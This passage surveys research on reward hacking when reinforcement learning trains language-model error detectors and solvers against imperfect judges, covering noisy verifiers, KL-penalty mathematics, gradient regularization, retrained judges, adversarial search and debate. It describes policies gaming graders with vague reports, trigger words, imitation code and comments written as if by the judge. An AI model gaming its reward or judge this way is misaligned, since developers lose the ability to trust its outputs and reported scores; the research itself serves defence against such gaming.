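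Error detectors are open to the same problem, because developers often keep a teacher's report if its verdict matches the gold label. About a fifth of the critiques that people checked for *Critique to Verify* were inaccurate despite passing this filter. Many of these may contain one-off mistakes that a policy couldn't repeat on other inputs. A habit such as vagueness is more dangerous because a policy can repeat it. Misra and colleagues found that RL can correct bad reasoning learned in SFT, but they rewarded correct final answers. Rewards from a judge that accepts the bad reasoning would reinforce it instead.

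### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Some researchers argue that RL works well enough with a faulty grader. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the results of the tests. In their main experiment, they inverted the test results of a whole group of rollouts with probability p. An inversion turns every advantage A in the group into −A, so the average advantage is

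(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

This leaves out a small formatting penalty that they did not invert. With 20% of groups inverted, the policy still gets 60% of the original signal, in the right direction. Late in training, the score was within 1 point of the uncorrupted result of 89.0% at every rate they tested up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. But the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the best score during training was about 8 points lower.

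Corrupting single rollouts lowered the best score more than inverting whole groups did, because it changes which rollouts in a group look best. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4% when single rollouts were corrupted, and to 89.1% when whole groups were inverted.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general rule for random errors. The direction and strength of the learning signal are set by J, the share of correct outputs the grader accepts (its true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts (its false-positive rate). A judge that accepts 80% of correct reports and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. If J is negative, training favours wrong reports.

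Both results assume that errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an output is correct. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors every time a problem came up, and they warn that their experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with real judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and ended at 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This looks like exploitation, but it isn't proof, because each judge had only one run and the small judge also made more errors.

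In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted random and systematic errors in a grader for sums with decimals. Random errors mainly slowed learning. Systematic rejections of correct answers usually had the same effect, because the policy could learn to avoid them. For example, when the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

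Wrongly accepted answers did more harm, and how much depended on the kind of answer the trigger appeared in. If the grader accepted any answer with a certain polite opening word, the policy added the word to mostly correct work, and its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. Gupta and Joshi's example of a keyword that ruined a model comes from the same study. The keyword was the name of a programming language, and the policy wrote imitation code with made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measured whether, before training, answers containing a trigger tended to be better or worse than average. Triggers that went with worse answers led to collapse if they were common, but usually disappeared if they were rare.

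They also showed that a grader with fewer errors can produce worse policies. One grader accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and another accepted them only on one side. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Some persistent errors do little harm. The tests in a popular set of programming problems accept certain wrong programs every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, using either these tests or a much larger set for the same problems. In the main comparison, the original tests gave 8.4 points more reward, but the resulting models scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems. Throughout training, about 15% of rewards went to programs that failed the larger set.

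Each weak test accepts particular mistakes on one problem, so a policy has no general trick to learn. When right and wrong programs both pass, they get the same advantage, so GRPO does not favour the wrong ones. A longer run could change this, since Yue and Vance's models memorised which wrong answers their grader accepted.

Zhang could predict which problems would produce wrong rewards by drawing 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.80 with what happened in training. This check resembles a measurement of exposure because it uses the policy's own outputs.

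### From short answers to error reports

A developer could measure exposure for a detector by sampling reports from the SFT model, having the judge grade them and comparing the accepted ones with known errors. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each starting policy and set of problems, equal to about 5% of the number of rollouts in one of their runs. A pattern that never appears in a sample that size would almost certainly earn fewer than 0.2 rewards per step at the start of RL, about a tenth of the lowest level at which they saw exploitation.

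The measurement is harder for bug reports than for their short answers. A simple program can recognise a lone symbol, but vagueness is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how vague a report must be to count. The sample also shows only what the policy does before RL. The elaborate refusals that Liu and colleagues found took hundreds of steps to develop, so an audit of the starting policy might have missed them.

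The direct evidence for exposure comes from experiments with a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, whole-number answers and artificially planted patterns, which replaced about a quarter of the SFT data in the main runs. Larger policies may find exploits outside the 14 known types. Model family may matter too, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted the contaminated data that changed two Qwen models of similar size. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in their review use a Qwen model.

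Lyu and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, as did Plesner and colleagues and Zhang. The policy was therefore not penalized for moving away from the SFT model, so a planted pattern could grow from 2% of the policy's answers to nearly all of them. With a penalty, the same exposure might lead to exploitation later or not at all.

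## The KL penalty: what it prevents and what it costs

The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for writing reports that the reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint, would rarely write. Developers use it to keep the policy's reports close to those the judge grades accurately. But the penalty applies to every unfamiliar report, whether it is an exploit or a real improvement, so it slows learning as well as limiting gaming.

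### The penalised objective

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref. For a given piece of work, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over every report y that the policy could write. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

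Suppose the reference model reports a missing check in 90% of its reports and a deadlock in 10%. A policy that splits its reports evenly between the two has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the reference. One that reports only the deadlock has a divergence of 2.3 nats, but one that reports only the missing check has a divergence of just 0.11. The penalty for increasing a rare kind of report can therefore be large, while the penalty for dropping it is very small. As a result, the KL penalty does little to stop a detector from no longer reporting a whole class of bugs that the reference model seldom reported.

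With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula. The reward r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), so the objective can be written as one sum:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

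The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*, where it is 0. So the best policy is π*, which is the reference model with each report's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

### When an exploit takes over

Z cancels when we compare two kinds of report, A and B:

new odds of A to B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

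Suppose a judge gives ordinary honest reports 0.6 and persuasive but empty ones 1.0, and the SFT model writes one empty report for every 300 honest ones. The table shows the odds of an empty report under the best policy for four values of β. The last column shows the odds of an honest report that traces the bug more carefully. These reports also score 1.0, and the SFT model writes one for every 10 ordinary ones.

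| β | Multiplier | Empty reports (start at 1 to 300) | Careful reports (start at 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 0.07 | 303 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 9.9 | 298 |

Empty reports become as common as ordinary ones when β is 0.4 / log 300, or about 0.07. They are a minor problem at a β of 0.1 but far outnumber ordinary reports at 0.05, so a developer who guesses β can easily set it too low.

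At a β of 0.1, careful reports spread and empty ones stay fairly rare, as the developer wants, but only because careful reports were 30 times as common as empty ones at the start. If the SFT model also wrote only one careful report for every 300 ordinary ones, as it might for a hard bug, the penalty would hold back careful and empty reports equally. The formula includes the judge's score and the reference probability, but not whether the report is true.

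A β too small to prevent a takeover can still delay one. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the penalty exerts no pull at first. The pull grows with the logarithm of the change in odds, and it balances the reward only once the odds have risen by the full multiplier. At a β of 0.05, empty reports overtake honest ones long before that point.

The formula also helps explain why the pattern a policy exploits first does not always dominate later. The acceptance rate is in the exponent, so when β is small, differences in acceptance rate eventually outweigh almost any difference in starting frequency.

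### The reference model's own bad habits

The penalty discourages departures from the reference model, so it doesn't correct faults already in that model. If careless SFT examples raise the starting odds of empty reports from 1 in 300 to 1 in 20, a β of 0.1 leaves the policy with 2.7 empty reports for every honest one, up from 0.18. A β of at least 0.13 would be needed to keep empty reports from outnumbering honest ones, and it would also slow all other learning.

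Two kinds of report that earn the same reward stay in their starting ratio, whatever β is. In the table, there are always 30 careful reports for each empty one. For this reason, *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the best policy as a filter that changes how often the grader accepts an output but not the mix of right and wrong outputs among those it accepts.

One experiment tested how far real training departs from a pure filter, using a model small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The model has about 100,000 parameters and answers 64 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers. On each problem, the grader accepts the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. Before RL, the wrong answer had, on average, 12.8% of the two accepted answers' combined probability. A pure filter would remove the rejected answers and leave this share unchanged.

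When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. All the problems train the same model parameters, so each problem that rejects an answer makes that answer less likely on the others too. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, no problem had this effect, and the average share was 16.0%, though the runs varied widely. With GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points. This is another reason to worry more about a judge that accepts a vague phrase everywhere than about one whose mistakes differ from file to file.

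A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, here the filter, which can make it less accurate. In the case with scattered mistakes, raising the penalty's weight β to 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers back to its starting value and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept the model from unlearning its original errors. This is a toy model with planted errors, but the same reasoning applies to any reference model with habits that training should remove.

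### How weak the usual penalty is

Recent runs use much smaller values of β than those in the table. Rahman and colleagues used 0.001 for Scout, which is also the default in their training library, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. At that value, the multiplier for a 0.4 gap in reward is e^400, a number with 174 digits. In the example, switching entirely to empty reports would gain 0.4 of reward and incur a penalty of only 0.0057, for a divergence of 5.7 nats. A penalty this small cannot prevent gaming by itself. Scout's reward came from gold labels, so a strong penalty was less necessary.

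Many developers leave the penalty out, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* omits it from its seeded runs. Hugging Face's TRL, another widely used training library, sets β to 0 by default. The *TRL documentation* describes this as common practice because several studies found the term unnecessary for GRPO. Those studies mostly trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, so they are weak evidence about training with a judge that accepts vague reports.

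A training log can make the penalty look weaker than it is, because many GRPO implementations average the KL term over tokens. If the policy has drifted by 50 nats over a report of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.05 nats per token, and with β at 0.001 the logged penalty is only 0.00005. However, in the formula that Hugging Face gives for the loss, the advantage is inside the same average, so the reward's effect on the policy shrinks by the same factor. The advantage should therefore be compared with 50 × 0.001, or 0.05, which is still small next to an advantage of 1 or 2. If a developer instead multiplies the per-token average by β and subtracts the result from the report's reward, the penalty really is only 0.00005.

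GRPO's scaling also changes the effective β, because dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation σ has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by σ. In a group with one empty report and seven honest ones, σ is 0.14, so the reward gap grows from 0.4 to 2.8. A β of 0.1 then acts like 0.014, far below the 0.07 needed to limit empty reports. To reach an effective 0.07 in such groups, the developer would need to set β to about 0.5. Since σ differs from group to group and changes during training, the formula gives only a rough estimate for GRPO.

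### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can sum over every possible report, so training programs estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy writes. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) sets out the usual estimators. Let s be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Then

K1 = −log s

K3 = s − 1 − log s

K1 and K3 both equal the true divergence on average. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If it has lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, and GRPO normally uses it.

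Two estimators with the same average can still train a model differently. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations of estimator and method by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems with known answers.

| | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
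|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable, with the best accuracy | Equivalent to no penalty on average, and often unstable |
| K3 | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, but less accurate |

Adding the k1 estimator of the KL divergence to the loss has no effect on average, because its gradient is the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. At any value of β, the term only adds noise.

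The penalty should raise the lowered token's probability again. K1 in the reward does this, because subtracting −0.69 adds 0.69 to the token's reward. Subtracting K3 instead reduces the reward by 0.31, which tends to lower the token's probability further. When K3 is in the loss, its gradient pushes the probability in the right direction, but this amounts to penalizing the KL divergence with the two models swapped, rather than the one in the objective.

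With β at 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for the Qwen model, and by 16% and 4% for the Llama model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in RL training, warns that K3 in the loss barely restrains the policy even at a reasonable β. That seems too strong, because changing β clearly affected accuracy in Shah and colleagues' runs with K3 in the loss. But the advice to put K1 in the reward is sound for a developer who wants the penalty to match the formula.

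In both stable set-ups, a smaller β gave higher accuracy, so the penalty lowers accuracy when the reward is exact and there is little to prevent. The penalty did help when the training program updated the policy on outputs from much older versions of it, which developers allow to save time. Some of those runs were unstable without a penalty but stable with a β of only 0.005.

### Does a penalty prevent regression?

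Several smaller experiments suggest that a KL penalty reduces the damage from RL but doesn't prevent it. In *Where to Look* (2026), models had to move to a target viewpoint. The SFT model succeeded 24.8% of the time, but after GRPO it succeeded only 15.0% of the time with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05, and 9.4% with β at 0.01. The stronger penalty preserved more of the original skill, but the model would have performed better without RL.

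*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that models trained with a small KL penalty coefficient β tended to write short answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned a reward. Either a larger β or a larger reward for the required format countered this.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were rare. The penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, and the experiment had no SFT model. It limited how quickly the policy changed rather than how far it moved from a trusted starting point, so the result is not evidence that a fixed reference model prevents gaming.

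### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of how gaming grows with divergence come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a cheap substitute for human judgement and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores.

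As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward after RL followed

R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats. By 100 nats it has fallen to 0.8, and by about 150 the policy is no better than at the start.

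A larger reward model gave a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training but did not game the reward model more, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

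Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward at each divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the smaller reward model's score at any given divergence, so the gap between apparent and real quality was larger. They turned the penalty off for all their other experiments, but warned that the result might depend on the training settings.

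If this holds for a detector, a developer with enough gold labels could train without a penalty and keep the checkpoint that finds the most real errors. That would be simpler than choosing β and would not require keeping a second model in memory. There is some evidence against it, discussed below with gradient regularization.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, however. Choosing the best of n outputs gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the original model. That is 2.4 nats for the best of 28, as in CriticGPT's search, and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. RL takes far more divergence to achieve the same gain in gold reward. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without making the policy better or worse.

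### Extreme errors in the reward

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small amount of gaming. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the chance that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, so huge errors are rare but not negligible. The paper proves that, in this case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence, yet their true quality is no better than the reference model's.

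For example, suppose the reference model writes a certain output once in a million times. A policy that writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference model. If the reward model mistakenly gives this output 10,000 points, the average reward rises by about 100, even though the policy's behavior is almost unchanged in the other 99% of cases.

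With a judge that scores reports from 0 to 1, the same change adds at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. GRPO's scaling also gives some protection, because a lone high score in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.47 however high it is. The risk applies more to a reward with no upper limit, such as one that adds points for every accepted bug in a list.

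Evidence from real reward models is also fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two of them on random text and on text from a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points.

For light-tailed errors, the result is more hopeful. As β shrinks, true quality under the best policy provably grows without limit. But the proof requires that quality has no upper limit and that the error is independent of quality. Neither is true of a typical error detector, because a report cannot be better than fully correct, and a judge's mistakes cluster on particular kinds of bad report, such as vague ones. A bounded score rules out the catastrophic case but doesn't prevent ordinary gaming. In the earlier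 example, empty reports took over under a reward that never exceeded 1.

### Gradient regularization

The KL penalty controls how far the policy moves and not in which direction, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in February, tried to steer the direction instead. They argue that gaming often means finding a narrow peak in the judge's score, where a certain arrangement of brackets earns full marks and a slightly different one earns nothing. True quality should not change so abruptly. They therefore maximise

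average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how the average reward changes with the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. When the gradient is large, tiny changes in the parameters have a large effect on the reward. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where that effect is smaller, and it does not use a reference model.

To apply gradient regularization, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller. In one set of runs, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the rollouts.

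Ackermann and colleagues trained two models on school arithmetic problems. One reward came from a rule that compared the final answer with the true one and checked the format. The other came from a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, which saw the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy after training.

| | 0.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, judge |
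|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When trained without the KL penalty, the larger model gamed the judge so thoroughly that it lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The penalty prevented this. When the judge gave the rewards, the smaller model scored only 3.5 points higher with the penalty than without it, which is within the variation between runs. When the rule gave the rewards, the same model scored 8 points lower with the penalty.

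Gradient regularization did best in all four columns, and with the judge it beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points. The figures for the larger model come from single runs, but the differences are large. Both models still did worse with the judge than with the rule, so better regularization did not make up for a bad judge.

These are accuracies at the end of training. In the smaller model's run without regularization, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping early would have preserved some of it, in line with Gao and colleagues' finding. In another experiment, on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues did stop runs early, and the KL penalty still improved results. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. But they chose when to stop using the training score,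 and a developer with gold labels might have picked a better checkpoint.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization may favour a region where the judge's score is flat but wrong, though they did not see this happen. Their models fooled the judge with odd brackets and invented HTML tags, which is consistent with a narrow peak in the score. But a judge that accepts "possible concurrency problem" from an error detector would probably accept dozens of similar phrases too. These phrases would form a broad, flat region, so gradient regularization might do little against vague reports or even encourage them. Nobody seems to have tested this on a detector.

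The same study examined a compromise called reference resets, in which the program replaces the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. After one round, the best policy is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). The second round uses that policy as its reference, so its best policy is proportional to π_ref e^(2r/β). Two rounds at a β of 0.1 therefore allow the same takeover as one round at 0.05.

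Resets worked better than any fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried with a 1-billion-parameter model writing summaries. The model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best ordinary penalty. Resets made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to long training between resets, which lets the policy settle into flatter regions. A developer who uses resets should check each new reference model against gold labels first, because the KL penalty will no longer discourage any exploit that model has already learned.

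### Choosing β

A developer can get a rough starting value from a sample of the SFT model's reports. If an unwanted kind of report earns g more reward than ordinary ones and starts at odds of 1 to n, the formula gives

β = g / log n

as the value at which it draws level. If the program divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, the developer should also divide this β by a typical standard deviation. The result may be hundreds of times larger than the usual 0.001. It can also be large enough to stop useful learning, which is why the choice needs an experiment.

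In the experiment, the developer trains copies of the same SFT model with different values of β, including 0, and saves checkpoints along the way. For each checkpoint, the developer samples reports on held-out work with known errors and measures the judge's average score, the accuracy against gold labels, and the divergence from the SFT model. The divergence estimate is the sum of K1 over all tokens in a report, averaged over reports. Dividing by the number of tokens would hide drift in long reports.

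Plotting gold accuracy against divergence, with one curve for each β, shows how the penalty affects training. If the curves lie on top of one another, as they did for Gao and colleagues, β only determines where the run stops, and the developer can use a small value and keep the best checkpoint. If a larger β gives higher accuracy at the same divergence, the penalty is improving what the policy learns and is worth keeping. If accuracy falls from the start for every β, as it may have done in *Where to Look*, the problem is in the reward or the training set-up, and changing β won't fix it.

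With 200 gold items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between curves mean little. The developer needs more items or repeated runs to separate two similar values of β. Separate curves for easy and hard bugs also help, since a detector can become vague on the hard ones while its overall accuracy still rises. Accuracy on the items used to choose β and the checkpoint will tend to overstate how good the chosen detector is, so its final score should come from gold items not used in that choice.

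## Other defences against gaming the judge

The KL penalty and gradient regularization restrain the policy without using information about which reports are bad. Other defences use that information, and a developer can apply them to the reward, the judge, the training setup or the update.

| Defence | What it does | Where researchers tested it | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | A program rejects malformed reports, whatever the judge thinks | Error detectors use format gates, but without a separate test of their effect | Almost none |
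| Retrained judge | The judge learns from the policy's own outputs | Mathematics, physics, general instructions | A second RL run, often on a larger model |
| Search for the judge's mistakes | A reward model learns from answers it scored wrongly | Harmlessness of chatbot answers | One search and one retraining before RL |
| Debate | An opponent contests each answer before the judge decides | Competition mathematics | An extra output per answer and more training steps |
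| Penalties and screening | A monitor flags suspicious rollouts, which lose reward or drop out | Code, medical answers, biographies | A monitor check per rollout |
| Gradient routing | Flagged rollouts train only parameters that the developer later removes | Arithmetic puzzles written as code, small language tasks | A monitor check per rollout, small added layers and usually some extra rollouts |

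Nobody seems to have tested the last five on an error detector.

### Checks before the judge

A gate is a condition that a report must meet before the judge's score counts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used one at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If an output lacks a valid reasoning section, a reward of −1 replaces the judge's score. A solution without a marked final answer also gets a negative reward.

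A program can check that the file named in a bug report exists, that the line number falls inside it and that any quoted code appears there word for word. When Kenton's team trained a critic against a weak judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was criticising, and the judge was easily swayed. A text search would have caught the invented quotations.

But a genuine quotation can be irrelevant, so a detector that writes "possible concurrency problem" can pass the gate by copying any line from the file. In the earlier example, such vague reports earned 0.40 and specific ones 0.275, and this gate would barely change either figure.

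A gate that uses the known location of the bug is much stronger. Suppose a report must quote the faulty line, and vague reports happen to do so 30% of the time. Their average reward falls to 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.12. Specific reports still average about 0.24, from the quarter that are correct, so they again score higher than vague ones. However, some bugs have no single faulty line. A correct report of the goose deadlock could quote either the line that takes the lock or the call inside the loop, and a strict gate would reject one of them.

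In GRPO, the penalty for a malformed report also affects how strongly the detector is trained against wrong reports. Suppose that in a group of eight reports, the judge accepts three, which get a reward of 1, and rejects four, which get 0, and the last is malformed. If the malformed report also gets 0, each rejected report has an advantage of −0.72. If it gets −1, the group's mean falls and its standard deviation grows, so the rejected reports' advantage shrinks to −0.35, about half as large. A reward of 0 for malformed reports is therefore probably better once the detector has learned the format.

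Developers can also write rules against exploits they already know. These rules take little effort, but the policy may switch to another exploit, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern. Requiring a stricter format can even lower accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues required solutions in numbered steps of limited length, accuracy peaked lower than it did without the requirement and then fell rapidly. They suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

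### Retraining the judge

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of problems, one with mostly simple numerical answers and one with complex answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. Three verifiers compared the model's answers with the reference answers. The agreement column below covers 168 cases on which the rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, so that column makes the program look worse than it usually is. The other columns give the trained model's average score over a range of tests.

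| Verifier | Agreement with people | Score after training on simple answers | Score after training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Rule-based program | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier worked well on simple answers, but on complex ones it left the policy worse than before training. On one competition test, the policy's score fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. The verifier's precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted nearly three times as many answers as it wrongly rejected, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that wrong acceptances do more harm. Free-text bug reports are closer to the complex answers because their wording varies.

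Aggarwal and colleagues train the judge on the kind of outputs it will grade. They sample answers from the policy, label them with a stronger model or a verifier, and use RL to train a judge that reasons before it scores. The judge then supplies the rewards for training the policy. They report that policies trained this way did better than policies trained with a prompted gpt-oss-120B as the judge, or with judges trained on other models' outputs. They also found that the judge has to be more capable than the policy. In one set of experiments, the judge had 32 billion parameters and the policy had 1.7 billion.

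This approach suits error detectors because a developer already has work with known errors. The sample of reports used to measure exposure can also be used to train the judge, once someone has marked which accepted reports identify the bug. The judge is then trained on the vague reports that this particular detector writes.

The judge trains on the policy's outputs from before RL, so its training data has no examples of exploits that appear later, such as the refusals that Liu and colleagues found. A developer could pause RL at intervals to retrain the judge, but each round needs new labels.

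### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Another option is to look for a judge's mistakes before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this for a reward model that has learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Take a model that tends to write bad answers, because its training data had the preferences reversed.
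2. Have it write a new answer. At each token, consider its most probable continuations and choose one that raises the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent.
3. If the finished answer scores higher than the known good answer, keep it as a mistake.
4. Do the reverse with a well-behaved model, to find good answers that score too low.
5. Add the mistakes to the training data in the correct order and retrain the reward model.

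They searched only around the 5% of pairs that the reward model had learned best, and this added about 10% to the training data. The retrained models were more robust on average when another model padded the test answers, misspelled harmful words or repeated harmful phrases, but slightly less robust when it capitalised harmful words.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine more mistakes, which could be chance. Policies trained with the new reward model also wrote less harmful answers, but the grader was Gemini, the same kind of model that helped check the method.

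For a detector, the second step would produce false bug reports that the judge scores highly, which are the reports a developer wants to find. Pathmanathan and Huang had to assume that an altered bad answer was still bad, but a developer with gold labels could check by comparing the report with the known bug.

With ten candidates for each token, the search needs 1,000 scores for a 100-token report. That is feasible for a reward model that outputs a number directly, but hardly for a large judge that writes out its reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang also warn that the search can't find every failure and doesn't explain the ones it finds. It covers only what the starting models can write, so the result, like a judge trained in advance, may not hold up against a policy that changes a lot.

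### Debate

In debate, a critic argues against each answer before the judge decides. This is meant to let a weak judge grade answers it could not grade alone, because it only has to check the flaws that a capable critic reports.

Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. A single policy played both roles under different prompts. As the solver, it wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes favoured the solver, the rewards were

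solver: r

critic: 1 − r

These rewards did not use the correct answers, which served only to measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's votes alone, without a critic, and with training on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls while the reward keeps rising |
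| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, or about 45% of the gap.

Without a critic, the policy gamed the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and later nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones fell steadily. With a critic, this correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the policy didn't develop the same tricks. It still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

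A developer with enough gold labels could stop the ordinary run at its peak and lose only about 2 points compared with the higher peak. The stability matters more to a developer without labels, who can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The policy gamed this judge faster. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critique, brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the third turn made no difference. They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, allowing draws, and using a critic that didn't learn. None of these three variations did better than training with the judge alone, and some did worse.

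#### The critic games the judge too

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The team then penalised critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This restored the balance between critic and solver, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

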